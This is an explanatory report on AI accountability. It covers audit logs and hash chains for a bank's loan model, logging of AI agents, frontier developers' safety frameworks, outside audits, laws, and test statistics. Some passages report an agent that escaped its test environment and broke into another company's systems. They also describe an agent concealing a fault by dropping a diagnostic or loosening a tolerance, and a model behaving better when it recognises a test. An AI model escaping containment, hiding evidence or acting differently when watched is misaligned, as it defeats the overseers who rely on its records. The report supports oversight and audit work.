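The entry below records the refusal of 3 March. The bank's software writes it when the loan officer closes the case. It includes the parts that ISO/IEC describe as typical (a timestamp, a source, an event code, a severity level and the data), but the bank chose which data to include, because Article 12 prescribes no fields for credit models.

| Field | Value | Question an investigator could answer |
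|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48211 | Is an entry missing from the sequence? |
| Time of score | 2026-03-03T10:42:07+01:00 | Which policy applied at that moment? |
| Source | Scoring server 2 | Do the odd results all come from one machine? |
| Event code | Refusal, reviewed by officer | How many refusals did officers review that month? |
| Severity | Routine | Did the software flag the case for attention? |
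| Application number | 20817 | Which letter and documents belong to the case? |
| Model version and hash of the model file | 4.2, 9f3c… | Did the model that passed the release gate produce this score? |
| Inputs and their origin | Income €2,400 a month (payslip), debts €19,000 and two missed payments (credit bureau) | Was a figure wrong, and who supplied it? |
| Range check | All inputs within the tested range | Had the developers tested the model on people like her? |
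| Score and cut-off | 0.11, 0.08 | Did the bank keep to its own limit? |
| Reason codes | High debt for income, missed payments | Did the letter give the same reasons? |
| Officer | 0352 | Does this officer ever overrule the model? |
| File opened and closed | 10:42:15, 10:42:55 | How long did the officer have the file open? |
| Officer's action | Upheld, no comment | Did the officer give a reason of her own? |
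| Previous hash and own hash | 71be…, c40a… | Has anyone changed the log since? |

Some fields are useful only together with other records. An investigator can use the version number to rerun the score only if the bank has kept that version of the model. The 40 seconds between opening and closing the file are an upper limit on how long the officer spent reading it, since she may have spent part of that time on the phone.

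### How a hash chain makes later edits detectable

Logs are weak evidence if the people they might embarrass can rewrite them. ISO/IEC require organisations to identify what protection their logs' integrity needs, and they mention tamper checks as a possible part of logging. One common technique is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash. The chain works like this:

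1. The software writes the first entry and computes its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the second entry and computes a new hash from the whole second entry.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. At the end of the day, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the bank's control, such as an external auditor.
5. To check the log, the auditor recomputes all the hashes from the first entry onward and compares the result with the stored copy.

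A small example shows how a hash chain reveals an edit. Suppose three entries contain only the scores 11, 6 and 9. Each entry's hash is the last three digits of 31 times the previous hash plus the entry's score, with zero as the starting hash. The first hash is 11. The second is 31 × 11 + 6 = 347. For the third, 31 × 347 + 9 = 10,766, which gives 766. If someone later changes the first score from 11 to 7, the hashes become 7, 223 and 922. The final hash no longer matches the 766 in the auditor's copy, so the auditor can tell that the log has changed. With this simple formula, a forger could easily find other scores that also give a final hash of 766. Real chains use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make this infeasible.

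The outside copy is essential because an administrator who can edit the log can usually recompute all the later hashes too, which makes the altered chain look consistent. The administrator could also delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. The auditor's copy reveals both kinds of tampering, but only for entries made before the latest copy was sent. If copies are sent daily, up to a day's entries can still be altered without detection.

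A hash chain protects only the entries the software wrote. If the scoring server fails to record an application, the next entry links to the one before the gap and the chain is still valid. If the software misreads an income of €2,400 as €1,400, the chain protects the wrong figure from undetected changes but does not reveal the mistake.

To find omissions, an investigator needs a second record from a different system. If the bank posted 1,000 refusal letters in March and the log contains 997 refusals, three entries are missing. A payslip can expose a false income in the same way. CEN's definition of an event helps a little, because it includes an expected change that does not happen. The bank's software could therefore log that the October review had not started by its deadline, but only if someone had set it up in advance to check for the review.

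### What logging costs

ISO/IEC acknowledge that logging adds complexity and expense, can slow a system down and increases its footprint. The storage needed depends on the data. If each entry for the loan model takes up two kilobytes, 200,000 applications a year need only 400 megabytes. A street camera recording at four megabits per second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, or nearly eight terabytes in six months. Keeping only the inputs that led to a match, as Article 12 allows, removes most of that data.

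Providers can also vary how often they record. ISO/IEC give the example of logging a data stream more frequently during a cyberattack. Providers must specify what happens if the log's memory fills up. Stopping the system when it can't log interrupts the service, but letting it run leaves a gap in the record, possibly during the attack that filled the memory.

Privacy is harder to deal with, because a thief who copied the loan log would have every applicant's finances. The sample entry leaves out the applicant's sex. Adding it would make the log more useful for finding discrimination but also more sensitive. Both drafts define de-identification, which removes the link between the data and the person. If the bank removed that link completely, nobody could reopen an individual refusal. As a compromise, the bank puts an application number in the log and keeps the names in a separate file that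 fewer people can open.

Deleting personal data conflicts with a hash chain, because removing an entry breaks the chain. A bank, for example, can avoid this by storing the personal data separately and putting only a hash of it in the chain. It adds a long random number to the data before hashing, so that nobody can work out someone's income by trying likely values. If the bank deletes the data and the random number, an auditor can still verify the chain, but nobody can check what the deleted data contained.

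The consequences of misjudging what will matter are the hardest to estimate. ISO/IEC warn that the relevance of events shifts as users' needs and operating conditions change. If the bank starts to suspect in October that the model disadvantages certain neighbourhoods, it can check earlier decisions only if it kept the applicants' addresses and can link them to the log. CEN respond with a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which improves later records but can't restore data that nobody collected. Recording everything would increase the privacy risk and make important entries harder to find, so a provider has to choose what to log.

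### Logging AI agents

The loan model returns one score from one set of inputs, but an AI agent, which chooses its own steps and calls software tools, can take hundreds of steps to produce one result. Suppose the bank uses an agent that reads payslips, queries a credit bureau, calls the loan model and drafts the letter. If the agent misreads a payslip, the loan model's log will show a correct calculation from a wrong income. To find the mistake, an investigator needs every log entry to include a common task number and a reference to the step that supplied each input. ISO/IEC require logging functions to allow this kind of tracing between events, but only where it is necessary for managing risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

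Many of the agent's tools belong to other organisations. The credit bureau keeps its own logs, perhaps for a different period, and its clock may differ from the bank's by a few seconds, which can make it unclear which event came first. A web page the agent consulted may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The bank therefore has to store what each tool returned, which takes more storage and increases the privacy risk. Rerunning the task is a poor substitute for these records because the language models that drive such agents can respond differently to the same input.

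The number of steps an AI agent takes can make its log hard to review. In July 2026, an agent in an OpenAI test escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days, according to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026). At 30 seconds per action, one person would need about 147 hours, or nearly four working weeks, to read such a record.

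A reviewer who reads entries one at a time can also miss the problem. DeBardeleben describes an agent whose task is to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by dropping a diagnostic that would have revealed a fault. Either change looks routine but conceals evidence that the scientists need. Dropping the diagnostic is especially hard to monitor because it also removes a measurement that the log was supposed to contain.

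DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. For logs, this means that separate software should record each request as it reaches a tool, and the agent should have no permission to edit or delete the record. ISO/IEC leave open whether AI systems can adapt their own logging as conditions change. An agent with that freedom could stop recording the steps an investigator would most want to see because logging slowed its work, even if it had no intention of hiding them. DeBardeleben reports no experiment, so it remains unclear how much more a separate recorder would catch. The case for one is strongest where the agent can make changes that are hard to undo, and much weaker for an assistant that only reads and summarises files.

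## Release thresholds and outside audits at frontier AI developers

The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still in testing at OpenAI, so a check just before release would have come too late. At frontier AI developers, training and internal use can themselves be dangerous, and some of the gates described in the companies' published safety frameworks now cover both. The laws that apply to these companies mostly require such a framework and let each company set its own limits.

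### From a capability threshold to a release decision

A framework starts from a capability threshold, for example the ability to give a science graduate serious help in making a biological weapon. The company tests its models for signs of this ability and sets a warning level below the threshold so it has time to act. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons or better protection of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. A senior person or committee then decides whether to go ahead, and the company publishes a report on the risks.

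The margin below the threshold matters because a model can gain abilities between tests. The 2023 framework from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. A model that passed at 10 units should therefore stay below the threshold up to 60. Anthropic also retested after every fourfold increase, so the next test would come at 40 units, before the buffer ran out.

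Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 and switched to informal estimates. In its running history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not support confident predictions of this kind. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. One of these is best-of-N, in which testers let the model try a task several times and keep the best result. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time, so a single attempt can greatly understate what a persistent attacker could get from it. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

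### How three companies define their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings. The fourth covers automated research. Anthropic treats this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, plausibly because of automation.

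Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

A July 2026 revision addressed a harder case, in which AI tools only prevent a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to fourfold a year without the tools, but they kept it at ninefold, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace would be unchanged even though the tools made a large difference. It wants the threshold to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

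In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares two statements Anthropic made about this threshold in November 2026. In its safety report on the model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. However, outsiders can test little when a threshold depends on a company's expectations.

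METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had already questioned an earlier assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and other confidential data for the review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

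OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has a High and a Critical level. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. An advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can, given suitable tools, "find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them". It can do this against many well-defended targets without human direction.

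The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets release thresholds called "critical capability levels". One covers models whose use in AI development has pushed progress well beyond its historical rate. The company runs early-warning tests to see whether a model is approaching a level. If a model reaches one, a governance body must accept a written argument for the model's safety before release.

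### What a company must do after a crossing

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025 Anthropic made a small change, removing sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its current security standard had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

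The February 2026 rewrite went much further by making the promise to pause depend on competitors. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the automated research threshold. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" pausing but has not promised to.

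Neither situation looks likely to arise soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Gaps that small would make a clear lead hard to show. The second situation requires strong evidence about every rival's confidential safety work. In most cases, then, crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to analyse and report its risks and carry out its own safety plans, but not to stop.

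Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This argument has some merit, and a conditional promise that a company keeps is worth more than an absolute one that it drops under pressure. But if every company makes its restraint depend on its rivals, all of them can continue without breaking their promises. Anthropic's one procedural safeguard applies when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, cannot approve such reasoning alone, and the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

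OpenAI loosened its release rule in April 2025. It had promised not to release any model that remained above "medium risk" after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate protections, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new structure as more sensible but not much of a commitment, because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

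Google DeepMind had added a similar condition in February 2025, when it warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted comparable ones.

Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, while staff tightened security and monitoring. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber activity.

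The threshold therefore affected how OpenAI trained and protected Astra, but it delayed the model's release by only a few weeks, if at all. OpenAI attributes the slowdown partly to the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed.

In November, Anthropic did more than its looser policy required. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, and that it was moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to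 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one; Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the written commitments of 12 companies. It scores each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores is published with a quotation and the reasoning behind it, so that others can check it.

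The criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification covers the search for dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Risk analysis covers how much risk a company will accept and which measurements would show that it had reached that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and whether the company checks that they work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

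| Group of criteria | Median company | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, three times the median.

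The gap is widest for governance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, which could have discovered the bank's missed October review. The median score for having a senior risk officer was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Other industries have used internal audit and senior risk officers for decades, and AI companies could adopt them without any advance in AI research. For risk analysis, however, suitable methods may be partly missing. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and even the combined best practice reached only 39%.

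The percentages depend heavily on the criteria, which come from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the authors. A company with a different but workable approach would lose marks. All the authors did the work at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, so its 34% applies to an earlier version with a firmer promise to pause.

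### What companies do in practice

A score of zero for internal audit means that the framework does not describe one. A large company may well have an audit department that its AI framework does not mention, and a company with a high score may not follow its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may differ from practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was.

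Scoring is more useful for identifying what companies have left themselves free to do. Most of the 12 used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, an outsider can rarely show that it broke the promise. The study also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. This finding is about the documents, so it does not depend on how the companies behave.

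Anthropic's framework provides for filters that block help with biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than the number suggests. Scoring would have missed this gap because nobody could have learned of it by reading the framework.

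The framework helped reveal the gap, because it requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and to describe noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards. Much of what the public knows about conduct at these companies also comes from their own disclosures. For its October 2026 account of its models' unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic investigated itself and chose what to publish.

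### Assurance levels for outside audits

An outside auditor could look for such gaps without waiting for the company to find them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims and to judge their practices against company policies, regulations and industry best practice. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally. Because audits differ in how much they can establish, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

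| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Examine the company more broadly, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less of what the company says for granted | Not yet feasible |
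| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This may include access to the inner workings of models, the training process, governance records, interviews with staff and records of how the company allocates its computing power.

An audit's assurance level affects whether the auditor would find gaps in monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. An auditor at AAL-1 might have tested the monitoring software and found that it worked without learning which runs it missed. At AAL-2, the auditor could have compared the list of monitored runs with the computing records and asked staff about the difference. At AAL-4, the auditor would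 also have to establish that the computing records were complete and genuine.

Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when its assumptions no longer hold. A major release or serious incident would trigger a new review, and automated checks would follow the parts of a system that change quickly. METR's review shows the need for these measures, since it covered models from 15 July but came out on 5 November, four days before Anthropic issued its safety report on a newer model.

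### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on the audited company for income has a reason to avoid findings that could lose it the next contract. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving between audit work and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. These measures limit the conflict of interest, but the company would still pay its auditor, and the proposal calls for urgent work on other payment models. A public body could, for example, appoint auditors and pay them from a levy on developers.

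Under Anthropic's own rules, its external reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve each reviewer. Anthropic promises a full external review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report both covers a model past the automated research threshold and has redactions that prevent readers from judging the risk. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its procedures. The check does not cover whether the results were safe.

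OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication.

METR thus works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator can become dependent on developers for access as well as money. METR needs access to confidential information from a few companies, and any of them could withdraw it after an unwelcome report. For its November review, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact non-public information. In return, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. That seems a reasonable compromise, since readers at least learn when something important is missing.

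The auditing proposal also has supporters with a stake in it. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if such audits became standard.

### Cost, secrecy and immature methods

Audits take money and staff time, and the safeguards they examine can cost more. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring increases the computing power needed for the activity it monitors by roughly 20%. Smaller developers might struggle with such costs, which is one reason to reserve the more demanding audits for the companies closest to the frontier, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

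Audit delays may matter more to the leading companies than audit fees. If an audit held up every release for six weeks, a company with a lead of a few months would lose much of it. Anthropic avoids this by sending its risk report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board, and asking for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has approved the report, and the models it covers are usually in use. The review adds little delay, but it can't stop a release. A compromise would be to require a finished audit only before the riskiest releases, such as the first model to cross a new threshold.

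Companies also worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. These worries are genuine. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed even its internal promise of unredacted risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms that test their defences. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, and AI tools could summarise data too sensitive to share directly. The public would still have to trust the auditor's summary, so the auditor's independence would matter more.

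Immature methods are a more serious problem. Anthropic calls its external reviews an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for them. If an auditor certifies a model using weak tests, people may be less careful than they would have been without the certificate. Brundage and colleagues respond by starting with AAL-1 and calling for research and pilot projects on the higher levels.

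But auditors can make many useful checks without better science. They can establish from logs whether a company switched its filters on, monitored every training run and got the right person's signature before release. The gap in Anthropic's filters was the kind of problem such checks can find. It is much harder to show that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere, and an auditor without a reliable method should decline to give a verdict on that.

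### What the law requires and companies have promised

Governments have started to build on the frameworks, mostly by requiring companies to publish them and report incidents.

| Rule | Start | Main duties | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
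| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties to the other two | Yearly from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | 2025, for companies that sign | Give regulators a framework that meets set criteria | Depends on the model |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Form an internal safety team | Companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

SB 53 covers models that companies use internally as well as those they release. Stelling and colleagues explain that the law lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine lets the state enforce what was a voluntary promise, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less or to use the kind of vague wording that the study found.

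Companies can also separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. Anthropic covers California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU code, while keeping its older framework for internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anyone who wants to know what a regulator could enforce has to read these compliance documents.

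New York's law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though those audits are still more than a year away.

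The EU's rules for general-purpose models are separate from its duties for high-risk systems. A company whose model poses "systemic risk" can show compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The code may already have widened the range of risks that companies' frameworks cover. In April 2025 OpenAI moved political persuasion risks from its Preparedness Framework to its terms of service. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly for the code, included risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

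Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for a US federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. He would let states go further in most areas. Anthropic cites a collective problem as its reason for weakening its promise to pause, and the federal law would address that problem by holding rivals to the same duties.

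For now, the federal government relies on the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

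## The statistics of scores, thresholds and alarms

Laws and company frameworks let organisations set most of the thresholds they have to meet. Whoever sets a threshold, probability limits how much a test or an alarm can show about whether a system meets it. Simple arithmetic shows these limits for the bank's loan model.

### How many clean tests a gate needs

Suppose the bank's software sometimes misreads a payslip, so that the loan model receives the wrong income. The bank wants this to happen to fewer than 1 applicant in 10,000. The developers run n test applications and find no misreadings. If the tests are independent and the true misreading rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The bank can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, at least 95% of such test runs would have exposed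 a misreading.

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact counts of the failure-free tests needed to show that a failure rate is below a given limit. They are 29 for 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. For 1 in 10,000, Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives 29,956. A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 tests for the same limit.

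Requiring zero failures can also reject good systems. Software that misreads 1 payslip in 20,000 has half the error rate the bank allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers true error rates about half the limit and recommends controlling both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. By its formula, such a system needs about 77,000 tests before the 95% interval around its measured error rate fits below a limit of 1 in 10,000.

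Tests of AI models are usually much smaller. The largest of eight widely used test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Another, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. That result is useful evidence about common failures but almost useless for rare ones, because a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would also get a perfect result 95% of the time. Companies could at least publish the upper bound. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

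The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, but developers often write test cases as variations on a template. If 30,000 payslips come in groups of 25 similar ones, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the payslips provide about as much information as 8,800 independent tests. The bank could then claim a failure rate below roughly 1 in 2,900.

A larger problem is that the tests may not resemble real use. Suppose the developers test the software only on payslips from domestic employers, while 2% of real applicants work abroad and have payslips in another number format. If the software misreads half of those, it fails for 1% of all applicants, a hundred times the bank's limit, and still passes every test. Kaur points out that finding no failures in testing puts no upper limit on failures in real use unless we assume some connection between the two. When Kaur compared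 two test suites with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the suites may still resemble real attacks.

The bank can reduce this problem by drawing its tests at random from actual applications, though next year's applicants may differ. A capable AI model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, in which case more tests of the same kind would not help.

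One hard test can provide as much evidence of safety as thousands of easy ones. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a standard test suite would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence, if an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one half as often. The 90% and 10% are invented, and a real team would have to measure its success rate on a model known to be unsafe. A hundred messages from one attacker, each building on the last, also count as only one trial.

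Adding a second control may not solve the problem either. Suppose an automatic check misses 20% of misread payslips and the loan officer misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 2% get past both. But both might miss the same blurred scans, in which case up to 10% could get through. *R-BED* recommends using this worst case unless there is evidence of independence. By that standard, the bank can't assume that the automatic check catches anything the officer would miss until it has tested them together.

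### Averages and separate floors

Many gates combine several measurements into one score, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose the bank marks a new version of its model from 0 to 1 on accuracy, security and fairness, and the marks are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40. The average is 0.77, so the model passes a threshold of 0.75. Requiring at least 0.60 on each mark would stop the release. If the average were the only condition, a model with two perfect marks could pass with 0.25 on the third.

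Each added floor gives a good system another chance to fail through measurement error. A system with a 95% chance of clearing each of five floors has only a 77% chance of clearing them all, if the errors are independent. That added risk of rejecting a good system seems reasonable where a failure on one mark can seriously harm someone. An average is still useful for choosing between versions that have cleared every floor.

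*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes an AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS) with five marks from 0 to 100, covering risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. A system receives a digital certificate for a particular use only if every mark meets the minimum for that country and field. An authority can later revoke the certificate, for example after a serious incident.

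For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each mark's confidence interval must also reach the floor. If a system scores 84 for human control, with an interval from 76 to 92, it passes a floor of 80 under the ordinary rule but fails under the strict one. More testing might narrow the interval to between 81 and 87, which would pass. The strict rule is a good idea because it puts the burden of thin evidence on the provider. But a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in the measurements. If the test for alignment measures the wrong thing, more testing will narrow the interval without making the score a valid measure of alignment.

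The specification also has a basic flaw, because it requires the risk mark to be above a floor, although Saparning defines that mark as the expected probability and severity of harm. Taken literally, this means a more dangerous system would pass more easily. The mark for effects on third parties has the same problem, and both scales would have to be reversed. The proposal reports no field trials of ADAS, only a plan to start with insurers and critical infrastructure in 2026 and 2027.

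In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) calculates a weighted average of four marks for a system. Each mark is 1 minus a measured problem: disagreement between fairness measures, the gap between groups in false positives, the gap in false negatives, and how much the disagreement changes when the cut-off moves slightly. The framework then places the system in one of five classes, from "deployable" to "blocked". Alsayed applied it to three versions of a face recognition model, using FairFace, a dataset of face images.

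| | Original | Balanced training batches | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between fairness measures | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| False-positive gap | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| False-negative gap | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Stability when the cut-off moves | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Published score | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Published class | Escalated | Restricted | Reassessment |

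A minimum of 0.60 on each mark would stop all three versions. Even in the best one, false-negative rates differ by up to 42 percentage points between groups, which a reader would not infer from a score of 0.71. The version trained with focal loss, which gives difficult examples more weight, is placed in a milder class than the original, although it is less accurate and has a slightly wider false-negative gap.

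The published scores also don't fit the formula. If non-negative weights that add up to 1 give the original model its published 0.48, they can give the balanced version at most about 0.68, but its published score is 0.71. Alsayed did not test the framework on a live system, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better release decisions.

### False alarms and the CUSUM rule

Once a system is in use, staff measure it repeatedly, and each measurement can raise a false alarm. If a weekly check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. If a bank runs this check on ten groups of applicants every week, it can expect 26 false alarms a year, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

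To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole year, the bank would need a weekly false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. That raises the limit from 1.6 to 3.1 standard deviations above the expected value, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the chance variation. With the higher limit, the bank would often miss small but real changes.

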